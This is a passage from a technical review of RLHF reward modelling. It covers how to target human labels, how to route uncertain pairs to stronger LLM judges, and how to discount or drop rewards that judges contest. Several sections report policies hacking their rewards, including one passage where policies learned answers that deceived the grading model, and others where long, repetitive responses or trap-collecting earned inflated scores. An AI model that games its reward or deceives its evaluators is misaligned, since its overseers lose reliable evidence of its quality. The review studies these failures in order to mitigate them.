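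*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) then built a benchmark around simulated teachers with human weaknesses. One teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another answers more randomly when the clips are close in quality, and a third puts more weight on the end of a clip. Others skip pairs in which neither clip is good, or declare a tie when the two are similar. On Quadruped, choosing pairs by variance or entropy again gave the best results over ten runs. A method that picked pairs as different from one another as possible did no better than random choice and took longer. PEBBLE had already shown a gain on this robot, so the comparison strengthens that result but doesn't extend it to new tasks.

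In the benchmark, when the teacher could declare ties, choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties than the other methods, yet the resulting policies still earned the highest returns. Selecting pairs by disagreement can therefore help even when it finds many near ties. A tie is informative if the reward model had scored the pair far apart, because training then pulls the scores together. This works only if reviewers may answer "equal", since forcing them to pick a winner in a near tie adds an essentially random label to the data.

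*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents a labelling platform that can select behaviour for labelling at random or by how uncertain the reward model is about it. The paper cites the B-Pref work for the view that random choice is competitive in many environments. The platform can also favour behaviour close to that of the current policy, on the reasoning that a label on something the policy no longer does is of little use, however uncertain the reward model is about it.

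### Confident contradictions

The difficulty may come partly from how one measures disagreement. Two reward models can both score a pair of responses about equally, or each can strongly favor a different response. In the first case the responses may be equally good, but in the second at least one model has learned something wrong, which a human label could correct.

One measure that separates the two cases is

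contradiction = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy here ranges from 0 bits, when the prediction is certain, to 1 bit, when it is 50-50. The table shows three invented pairs of responses, each scored by two reward models.

| Chance that A is better, according to each model | Entropy of the average | Variance | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
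| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 95% and 5% | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The entropy of the average is the same in all three rows, so it cannot distinguish a tie from a contradiction. The other two measures can, as long as one calculates the variance from predicted preferences, as Christiano and colleagues did. The variance of score differences can be high even when the models agree about the winner. If one model puts A ahead by 5 points and another by 9, the variance is 8, but the Bradley-Terry formula turns these leads into probabilities of 99.3% and 99.99% that A is preferred, so a reviewer would be wasting time on the pair.

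*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) used an equivalent form of this contradiction measure, the average divergence of each model's prediction from the ensemble's mean, to score clips that did not exist yet.

### Asking before deployment

Their method, ReQueST, generates its questions instead of waiting for the policy to produce them. It first learns from recorded behaviour how the environment works, so that it can imagine new clips. It then searches for the clip that maximises

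usefulness of the question + λ × log(probability of the clip)

where the second term keeps the clip realistic and λ sets how much realism counts. A person labels each moment in the clip as good, unsafe or neutral, the ensemble trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats. The policy goes to work only when the person is satisfied with the reward model.

ReQueST looks for four kinds of useful clip: those that score highest on the contradiction measure, those that differ most from the clips already labelled, those with the highest predicted reward, and those with the lowest. The search for high rewards matters most for deferral, because it can expose errors that all the reward models share. If they all overrate a trick, it will appear among the clips they rate highest, and the person can mark it down.

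Reddy and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with a goal and a trap. The agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. Reward models trained on real clips learned nothing about the trap, and agents that used them failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. The researchers had designed the task so that ordinary training would rarely reach the trap, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about other tasks. They also used simulated users rather than real people.

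The best value of λ varied by task. In the navigation task, the method needed to be able to generate positions that the agent could not have reached. In a car-racing game, it worked best when the clips stayed realistic. Unrealistic clips can also be hard for people to judge, a problem that tests with simulated users do not show. The equivalent for a language model would be to search for responses that get high scores from every reward model and show them to people before training begins.

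### Targeted labels for language models

Language models make it easy to obtain a cheap label for every pair, so the problem becomes finding the labels that are wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this with a language model, a single reward model and a small number of human labels:

1. GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, picks the better response in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these choices.
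3. For each pair, the system subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one, and sorts the pairs by this gap.
4. People label pairs near the bottom of the list, where the reward model does not support GPT-4o's choice.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and on the GPT-4o labels with large gaps, and the process returns to step 3.

The reward model can reveal errors in its own training labels because it learns the patterns that most of them share. A label that breaks these patterns gets a small or negative gap. If the gap is strongly negative, the system reverses the label without human review. For instance, if labels with gaps above +2 look reliable, the system reverses those with gaps below −2, and human reviewers start labelling at −2 and work upward.

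This check would miss a consistent error. If GPT-4o always preferred the longer response, that preference would become the pattern, and the wrong labels would have large positive gaps. As a safeguard, people review a sample from the top of the list, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. Their review should expose a large mismatch with what people want but could easily miss a narrow one.

Xu and colleagues measured how often the reward model agreed with human preferences on held-out pairs from two public datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries:

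| | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| With human labels for 6–7% of the data | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| After relabelling all the data and retraining | 91.8% | 89.6% |

Targeting pairs for human labelling was much more efficient than choosing them at random. With human labels for 6% of the data, each targeted label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a random one on the conversations, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries. A weaker labeller, GPT-4o mini, started up to 5.6 points behind GPT-4o, but the gap almost disappeared once people had labelled 10% of the data.

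The experiments also show that the benefit of human labels depends on how they are used in retraining. The full method repeats each human label several times in the training data and leaves out a band of doubtful GPT-4o labels. Five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on the conversations from 75.0% to 87.7% with these two steps, but only to 75.8% without them. A few hundred corrections have little effect in a large pool of older labels that still contains the errors they were meant to fix. A system that adds deferred verdicts to its reward model's training data would need to give them extra weight for the same reason.

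Collecting the labels over several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once, because the researchers could use each new reward model to find where more labels would be useful. Very small batches brought no clear further benefit, and the researchers recommend splitting the labeling budget into about two batches.

Xu and colleagues then used the improved labels to train language models with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. On the conversations, the resulting model beat its starting point 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a model trained entirely on human labels. They attribute the gain to removing noisy labels. But another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the comparisons, so the result does not show that people would prefer the model trained on fewer human labels.

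### When the reviewer is wrong

The case for asking people assumes that their labels are mostly right. In the B-Pref tests, Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers often led to poor performance, even when the teacher erred only 10% of the time. Softening the labels during training, so that the reward model treats no answer as certain, brought only marginal gains. Letting the teacher declare ties or skip pairs helped more, and on Quadruped it gave better results than a perfect teacher that had to pick a winner every time.

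Real people also make errors that a random 10% error rate does not imitate. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in each clip, but some still rewarded a policy for heading in a promising direction. The policy then got stuck repeating moves that earned this approval and led nowhere. Human labels were clearly worse than simulated ones in three of the nine games and better in only one. But in Montezuma's Revenge, part of the gap arose because the contractor penalised the character's death and the game score did not. Measured against the score, that penalty counts as an error, though a person may want the policy to avoid dying.

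### Where real people took part

The studies differ in who answered the questions and in whether the policy was learning at the time:

| Study | Setting | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Live reinforcement learning | Contractors and sometimes the researchers; simulated for the comparison with random choice |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Live reinforcement learning | Mostly simulated, some contractors |
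| Reddy and colleagues, ReQueST | Before deployment | Simulated |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Live reinforcement learning | Simulated for the comparison with random choice; the researchers for new behaviours |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | Live reinforcement learning | Simulated |
| Mehta and Losey | Robot arm, without reinforcement learning | Simulated and real users |
| Yuan and colleagues | Offline, on recorded behaviour | Crowd workers |
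| Xu and colleagues, RLTHF | Offline, on existing preference pairs | Human labels from the same datasets as the fully human-labelled baseline |

The gains from disagreement in PEBBLE and B-Pref come from simulated teachers, which never tire and all apply the same fixed standard. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated and human labels often differed, so these gains may not carry over to real reviewers. The live studies with real people trained policies for games and simulated robots. RLTHF did train language models, but on a fixed set of responses, so no policy could adapt to the remaining flaws in the reward model.

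## The case for asking a stronger model

A second opinion is most useful if it arrives before the policy has changed, and a model can give one in seconds. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu and colleagues sent uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, which handled 200 requests a minute. The training run that relied on it most used 21,363 verdicts, which would take about 107 minutes at that rate. At five minutes per pair, human reviewers would have needed about 1,780 hours.

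Sending every pair to the judge would still slow training. A reward model needs about as much computation as a language model uses to generate one token, a fragment of a word. A reasoning judge often writes more than 1,000 tokens before it reaches a verdict.

### Measuring uncertainty with a single model

Xu and colleagues trained a single reward model, instead of an ensemble, on 6,766 human-labelled pairs of responses. They based it on the small language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model takes both responses in a pair as input and outputs the difference between their rewards, which avoids relying on individual scores, whose overall level is arbitrary. It also estimates how far a new pair lies from its training data.

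The network first condenses the pair into a list of numbers, h. The output layer then turns h into D features:

φ(h) = √(2s² / D) × cos(Wh + b)

W and b are random numbers that stay fixed during training, and s sets the scale. These features approximate a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty is low near its training examples and high far from them. The raw reward difference, g, is a weighted sum of the features.

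After training, one more pass over the data computes a matrix Σ, which records how much uncertainty remains in each direction of the feature space:

Σ⁻¹ = τI + sum over training pairs of q(1 − q) φφᵀ

Here q is the predicted chance that the first response is better, I is the identity matrix and τ is a constant. Every training pair adds to Σ⁻¹ and so reduces the uncertainty about pairs with similar features. The uncertainty of a new pair is

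u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where λ is a scaling factor. The lowest possible value is 1, and u grows as the pair looks less like the training data. The model reports g / u as its reward difference, so it moves its verdict on an unfamiliar pair towards a tie.

The system calls the judge when u exceeds a threshold. A value of g near zero does not trigger a call, because it may only mean that people disagree about the pair, which a stronger model can't change. The model with the extra layer was slightly less accurate than an ordinary version, scoring 87.3% compared with 87.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

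### How a verdict enters the update

The policy generated four responses to each prompt, which makes six pairs. If the reward model scores response A 0.6 points above B, 0.3 above C and 0.3 below D, then A's RLOO advantage is the average of these differences, (0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.2.

If only the pair of A and B is above the threshold and the judge prefers B, the system replaces +0.6 with −2.2, again assuming a confidence of 90%. A's advantage falls by 0.93 points to −0.73, B's rises by the same amount, and C and D keep theirs. At an assumed confidence of 99%, the system would use −4.6 instead of −2.2, and the verdict would shift the advantages of A and B nearly twice as much. The system assigns the same confidence to every verdict except a tie, so a mistaken verdict moves the policy as strongly as a correct one.

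### Results on benchmark pairs

Xu and colleagues tested the router on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons in which the worse response is sometimes the more elaborately written one. They compared it with a system that sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
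| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Routing 44.1% of pairs to the stronger model raised accuracy by 13.9 points. Random routing raised it by 9.1 points, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the better judge and one third from choosing which pairs to route.

The gains were largest on tasks where a judge can work out the answer. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 78.3% on code and from 59.5% to 83.5% on mathematics, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% on chat, which depends more on personal preference.

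The judge took longer on uncertain pairs. At the 44.1% rate, routing by uncertainty took 3,007 seconds in total and random routing took 2,615. Excluding the 518 seconds that the reward model needed by itself, routing by uncertainty took 19% more time for the same number of calls. Interpolating between the reported results suggests that if random routing had used the extra time to send more pairs, the advantage of routing by uncertainty would have shrunk from 4.8 points to about 3.4.

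### A smaller gain in training

Xu and colleagues then trained policies with the router on about 20,000 prompts. They tested them on Arena-Hard, where a strong language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model. The starting model won 24.5% of the comparisons. The trained policies won the following shares:

| Pairs sent to the judge during training | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
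|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

The best router added 1.7 points, compared with 13.9 on RM-Bench. Even that gain is uncertain, because scores probably vary by a point or more from run to run. This would explain why random routing at the lowest rate did worse than using no judge, even though the judge, DeepSeek-R1, is much more accurate than the reward model. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the best router raised the average from 7.65 to 7.71, but one of the random runs also reached 7.71.

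Part of the gap arises because the training run sent 18% of pairs to the judge, not 44%. On RM-Bench, sending between 11% and 27% of pairs gained only about 4 to 9 points. Arena-Hard also measures the quality of whole answers rather than the accuracy of verdicts.

More accurate verdicts don't always produce better policies, either. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions with judges that either marked each rubric item true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With the stronger of two judges, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false marks in all four settings, measured against a majority vote of three larger models. Yet the ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they led to fewer ties. A group in which every response has the same reward gives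 GRPO no training signal.

A larger judge can be the worse choice. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a probe, which is a lightweight scorer built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its judgments. The probe learned from 500 responses that GPT-4o had labelled for about $2.43. The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643 on science questions, while the policy trained with the larger judge scored 0.594. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 hours with the larger judge.

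Reasoning judges are also vulnerable to reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that were trained with small judges and then scored by a larger model that served as the standard of quality. Judges that did not reason were easy to hack. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well, but by learning a type of answer that deceived the larger model too. One small policy used such answers to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a later version of Arena-Hard. A rise on Arena-Hard, including the 1.7-point rise, is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer a policy's answers.

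### Newer judges and routers

Current judges are better than DeepSeek-R1, which dates from January 2025. DeepSeek-R1 judged 78.9% of RM-Bench's hard pairs correctly, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 90.1% correctly in a sample of such pairs that *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used to study a newer router.

Their first judge is JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. It costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and typically answers in 0.15 seconds, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. The router accepts JEV's verdict if its probability is high enough and otherwise asks GPT-6 Astra. For the first two tests below, the researchers fixed the threshold at 90% in advance. The third was a live test on two new sets of questions, with stricter thresholds chosen using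 100 labelled pairs for each set.

| Test | JEV alone | Router | GPT-6 Astra alone | Pairs sent on | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| New questions | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The router kept the stronger model's accuracy in all three tests, but it saved little where the questions were hard. JudgeBench and the new questions mostly require picking the correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and code, and JEV's judgments on them were often uncertain.

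The router is less reliable when a response's style is misleading. When the worse response was more elaborate, 7.9% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate. Li and colleagues did not train a policy with the router. A policy in training could learn to write in the style that JEV overrates, and the router would accept many of the resulting errors without sending them to GPT-6 Astra.

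The second opinion can also come from the same model, if it reasons for longer. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that first names the better response in one token and reasons at length only when it is unsure. It scored 87.9% on RM-Bench, compared with 81.9% for the router of Xu and colleagues, though it started from a newer base model. Across three benchmarks, it reasoned at length on 61% of cases, which included 1,459 of the 1,523 errors in its quick verdicts that reasoning could fix. *CAMEL*, a similar system by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), scored 74.8% on RM-Bench with quick verdicts only, 81.9% when it reasoned about uncertain pairs and 84.2% when it reasoned about every pair.

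### What human and model labels cost

At GPT-6 Astra's price per judgment, the 21,363 calls in the training run would cost about $260. Judging longer tasks costs more. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging how well AI agents operate computers, reports that the two best judges were right on 67% to 70% of its hard cases and cost $45 to $100 to judge the full set once. That is too expensive for training, which can require millions of calls, according to the paper.

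Human labels cost far more than model labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the results from each kind of preference data for the same money. It estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. A synthetic pair, written by one model and labelled by another, cost $0.0102 for a test of helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. Labelling made up about 99% of the synthetic cost because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. For helpfulness, a budget of $1,000 bought 769 human-labelled pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones.

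The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on budgets from $100 to $1,000, and added a $13,000 budget for human data. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which more of it made little difference or made the models worse. At every budget where they tested both, synthetic data matched or beat human data. On helpfulness, human data overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summaries, it never caught up. With human data, Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate initially fell from 41% to 20% at 230 pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

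These results favour using a model to label in bulk, but they have limits. A language model judged the win rates, though it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The human datasets also varied greatly in quality, and training on one of them, which inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, made all three models worse. The comparison also covers fixed datasets, not verdicts given during reinforcement learning.

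Splitting the $13,000 between human and synthetic data generally did worse than the better source alone. But the human-labelled pairs in these mixtures were not chosen to correct the model's errors. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data would raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping. The RLTHF experiments suggest that it can, since a small share of well-chosen human labels greatly improved a reward model.

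### Errors that both models share

The main objection to asking a stronger model is that it may make the same mistakes as the reward model. When it does, the wrong reward stays in place, and comparing the two models' judgments can't reveal the error.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often language models repeat JEV's errors. They compared JEV with three fast, low-priced language models on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. They then took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets of dialogues, essays and other texts rated on a scale. The language models gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, whereas 50.3% would be expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so in 94.8%.

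Routers that started with JEV therefore gained little accuracy, and their main benefit was lower cost. With the low-priced models as second judges, they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds tuned on the test data.

Some of these cases may not usefully count as errors. In data where several people rated each item, 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. The models may agree on an answer that some people would also give.

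Errors overlap much less on questions with a correct answer. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. But having a correct answer doesn't help much if the judge can't check it. Li and colleagues asked three models whether responses contained false statements, without giving them a source to check against. The models agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, yet their average confidence was above 90%. With confidence that high, a router would send few of these cases to a stronger model, and a stronger model without access to the facts might do no better.

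Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's own uncertainty to allow further levels of routing, with the most uncertain cases sent to people. Human labels would then cover responses that the policy produces but the reward model has never seen. A strong judge's confidence could help to select these cases. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra was less confident in a randomly chosen error than in a randomly chosen correct verdict about 91% of the time. But it was at least 90% confident in a quarter of its JudgeBench errors and 41% of its RewardBench errors, so reviewers would not see these errors if they received only verdicts with confidence below 90%.

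## The case for discounting or dropping contested rewards

A second opinion takes time or money, and it can still be wrong. Instead of waiting for a reviewer, training can rely less on disputed scores by lowering them or leaving those rollouts out of the update. A policy produces thousands of rollouts, so training can do without a few, and a wrong reward does more harm than a missing one. A dropped rollout has an advantage of zero, so it doesn't move the policy.

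### Two cautious rewards

The simplest cautious reward is the lowest score in the ensemble:

worst-case reward = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_K)

A trick must then fool every reward model to earn a high reward, whereas fooling one model is enough to raise the average. The other common choice subtracts a multiple of the variance:

penalised reward = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets how much disagreement costs. In this invented example, three reward models score three responses, λ is 0.25, and the variance divides by K instead of K − 1:

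| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Response B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Response C | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5.5 |

A has the highest mean, B the highest minimum and C the highest penalised reward. C ranks first on penalised reward only if λ is between 1/16 and 1/2. A ranks first below that range, and B ranks first above it.

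Both rewards are based on the assumption that a contested response is bad. If the third model is mistaken and A is the best answer, training still pushes the policy away from A. The models' scores also need a common baseline. If one model scored everything ten points lower than the others, its score would always be the minimum, and the other two would have no effect.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives both rewards from a single formula:

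cautious reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, which many training runs subtract from the reward when the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is very small. In between, it is approximately the mean minus variance / (2β), so a developer can set λ to 1/(2β) instead of tuning it. With a β of 2, which corresponds to the λ of 0.25 in the table, the full formula gives 3.2 for A, 5.0 for B and 5.5 for C, so C still scores highest.

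*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a condition under which this kind of penalty works for picking the best of several finished responses. The lowered score must not exceed a response's true quality, and for good responses it must be close to the true quality. This holds if uncertainty is small for typical responses and large for strange ones. It fails when a response is both unusual and good, because the penalty lowers its score along with those of responses that exploit the reward model.

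### Early evidence from ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test these rewards in training language models. Having people rate every response would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model chose the better of two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of its choices to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. The five models differed only in the order of their training data and the random starting weights of their last layer.

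The researchers looked for overoptimisation, where the small models' scores keep rising while the gold score falls. They began with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses (up to 12,500 here) and keeps the one with the highest reward. Using an ensemble instead of a single reward model raised final gold scores by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

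For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the minimum and the variance penalty only reduced overoptimisation and did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final score was lower.

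The ensemble's variance during PPO suggests why the penalty helped. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on the average score, but by only about 20% when it trained on the penalised reward. A policy that maximises the average drifts towards responses that the models score very differently, because some of those have inflated scores. The penalty removes the incentive to produce such responses, but it does not protect against errors that all the models share.

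These experiments used small models and a simulated human. The labels were flipped at random, whereas an annotator's habits might favour some types of answer. The reward models also stayed fixed during training, so Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles bring similar gains when people keep supplying new labels, as they do under deferral. Later work has extended the idea to other forms of training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), for example, uses an ensemble minimum for policies that learn directly from preference pairs.

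### Newer forms of discounting

A developer can also leave the reward alone and make it more expensive for the policy to act on uncertain scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, do this by weighting the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward:

objective = reward − variance × log(new probability / starting probability)

If the policy makes a response twice as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.35 at a variance of 0.5 and 2.8 at a variance of 4. The policy can therefore move freely towards responses with reliable scores, but only slightly towards the others.

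They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty. Ten reward models supplied the rewards and variances, and a larger reward model measured the results. The average score was about the same, at 0.34 with the new penalty and 0.31 with the KL penalty. But only 5% of the policies trained with the new penalty ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 29% of those trained with the KL penalty.

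The share of bad results also fell in six tests with other models, in one case from 36% to 7% and in another from 48% to 41%. In those tests, a language model gave a range of plausible scores for each response. The training reward was a random draw from that range, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. The uncertainty estimates were therefore correct by construction, unlike a real ensemble's.

Ensembles also require a developer to train and run several reward models, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use one model that predicts a range for each reward. A held-out set of rated responses calibrates the width of the ranges so that they contain the true rating about 90% of the time. A wide range counts as a noisy measurement, and the method shrinks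 the GRPO advantage accordingly:

advantage = S / (S + N) × (reward − group mean) / √S

N is the noise variance of the rollout's own score, which grows with the width of its range. S is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. The factor S / (S + N) is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the need to discount or drop contested rewards with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long, repetitive one scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

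The formula solves only half of this problem. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long response and 1 for each of the others. The long response's advantage then falls to about +0.40, but the good answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to about −0.22. The formula still subtracts a mean that includes the score of 20 from the good answer's score, and it now divides the result by a smaller number.

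So far, the method has been tested on predicting ratings in fixed datasets, not on training a policy. On the half of a test set where it was most certain, the model explained 54% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. The figure was 40% for an ordinary ensemble on its own most certain half, and 36% for a random half. Pan and colleagues warn that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the calibration data, which is when they are most needed.

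*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* divides instead of subtracting:

discounted value = value / (1 + λ × uncertainty)

The uncertainty combines disagreement within an ensemble and disagreement among several annotators, who are simulated in the experiments. With λ = 1 and an uncertainty of 1.5, a value of 10 becomes 4. An advantage of division is that it never makes a positive value negative, however uncertain the value is. But it turns −10 into −4, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no natural zero, so a developer would have to choose one before dividing.

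The paper's main test used a grid in which an agent could reach a goal worth 10 points or collect points from traps it was supposed to avoid. Discounting cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. The paper treats this drop as intended, because the high reward had come from the traps. But an agent that regularly reached the goal should have averaged more than 1.2, so the agent seems to have avoided the traps largely without learning to do the task.

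### Dropping contested rollouts

Discounting still uses the contested score, while dropping ignores it. In the experiments in *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues had two LLM judges rate each rollout against a rubric. If the range of the ratings, as a fraction of the largest possible range, exceeds a threshold, the method, RaRE, replaces the rollout's reward with the mean reward of the uncontested rollouts in its group. The new reward equals the group mean, which GRPO subtracts, so the rollout's advantage is exactly zero.

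The replacement also protects the other responses in the group. If judges had disagreed about the long response in the practical tip example, its score of 20 would become 5.3, the average of the other three. The good answer's score of 8 would then be above the mean, and its advantage would rise from −0.15 to about +1.4.

Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions and tested it on the English part of HealthBench. One pair of judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave whole-number ratings, which the researchers averaged. For the other pair, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, they read the probability that each judge assigned to each rating from 1 to 5. They used these to calculate an expected rating, and gave less weight to a judge whose probabilities were spread over several ratings. GPT-4o mini graded the final answers, but because it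 had also been a training judge, the researchers had another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade some of them again:

| Source of the training reward | Graded by GPT-4o mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 | – |
| The same, with contested rollouts dropped | 0.347 | 0.322 |
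| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | – |
| The same, with contested rollouts dropped | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Averaging two judges was no better than using the better one alone. Dropping about 5% of the rollouts raised the score of the Gemini and DeepSeek pair from 0.307 to 0.347, slightly above the best single judge. Combining dropping with confidence weighting did best under both graders. Its judges cost $4.46 per training run, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o, a stronger model, as the only judge. The policy trained with GPT-4o scored just 0.335.

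The gain from dropping alone is less certain. When GLM-5.3-Flash graded the answers, the averaged pair with dropping scored below DeepSeek alone. In another run, GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by itself and DeepSeek only identified contested rollouts. The score barely rose, from 0.339 to 0.342. When dropping was combined with a plain average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, the policy scored 0.295, well below the score with either judge alone.

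The threshold had an erratic effect too. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored as follows:

| Threshold | Rollouts dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Scores probably vary between training runs by about as much as the method gains, which would explain the otherwise puzzling result that dropping 2% of the rollouts hurts while dropping 5% helps. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test prompts but not for this variation. Liu and colleagues did repeat the training five times for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

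### What the judges were disagreeing about

Liu and colleagues also examined rollouts that the filter removed in later runs, which paired GPT-4o mini with a newer DeepSeek model. One question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential rubric item was a clear statement that they should not. The response said that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Another response named the right hormone but left out an explanation that the rubric required. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.00, and DeepSeek rated it 2.63.

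In the bone marrow case, DeepSeek's low rating followed the rubric, but the filter discarded it. A reviewer with the rubric could have resolved the disagreement in a minute and kept the correct penalty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove rollouts in which one judge detected a safety problem that the other missed.

Cases like these were common. The filter removed about a quarter of the 25,600 rollouts in those runs, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those removed. Most of the disagreement therefore came from a consistent difference in strictness between the judges. A developer could correct for part of this by subtracting each judge's average rating before measuring disagreement. The remaining gaps would be better evidence that a particular rollout is hard to judge.

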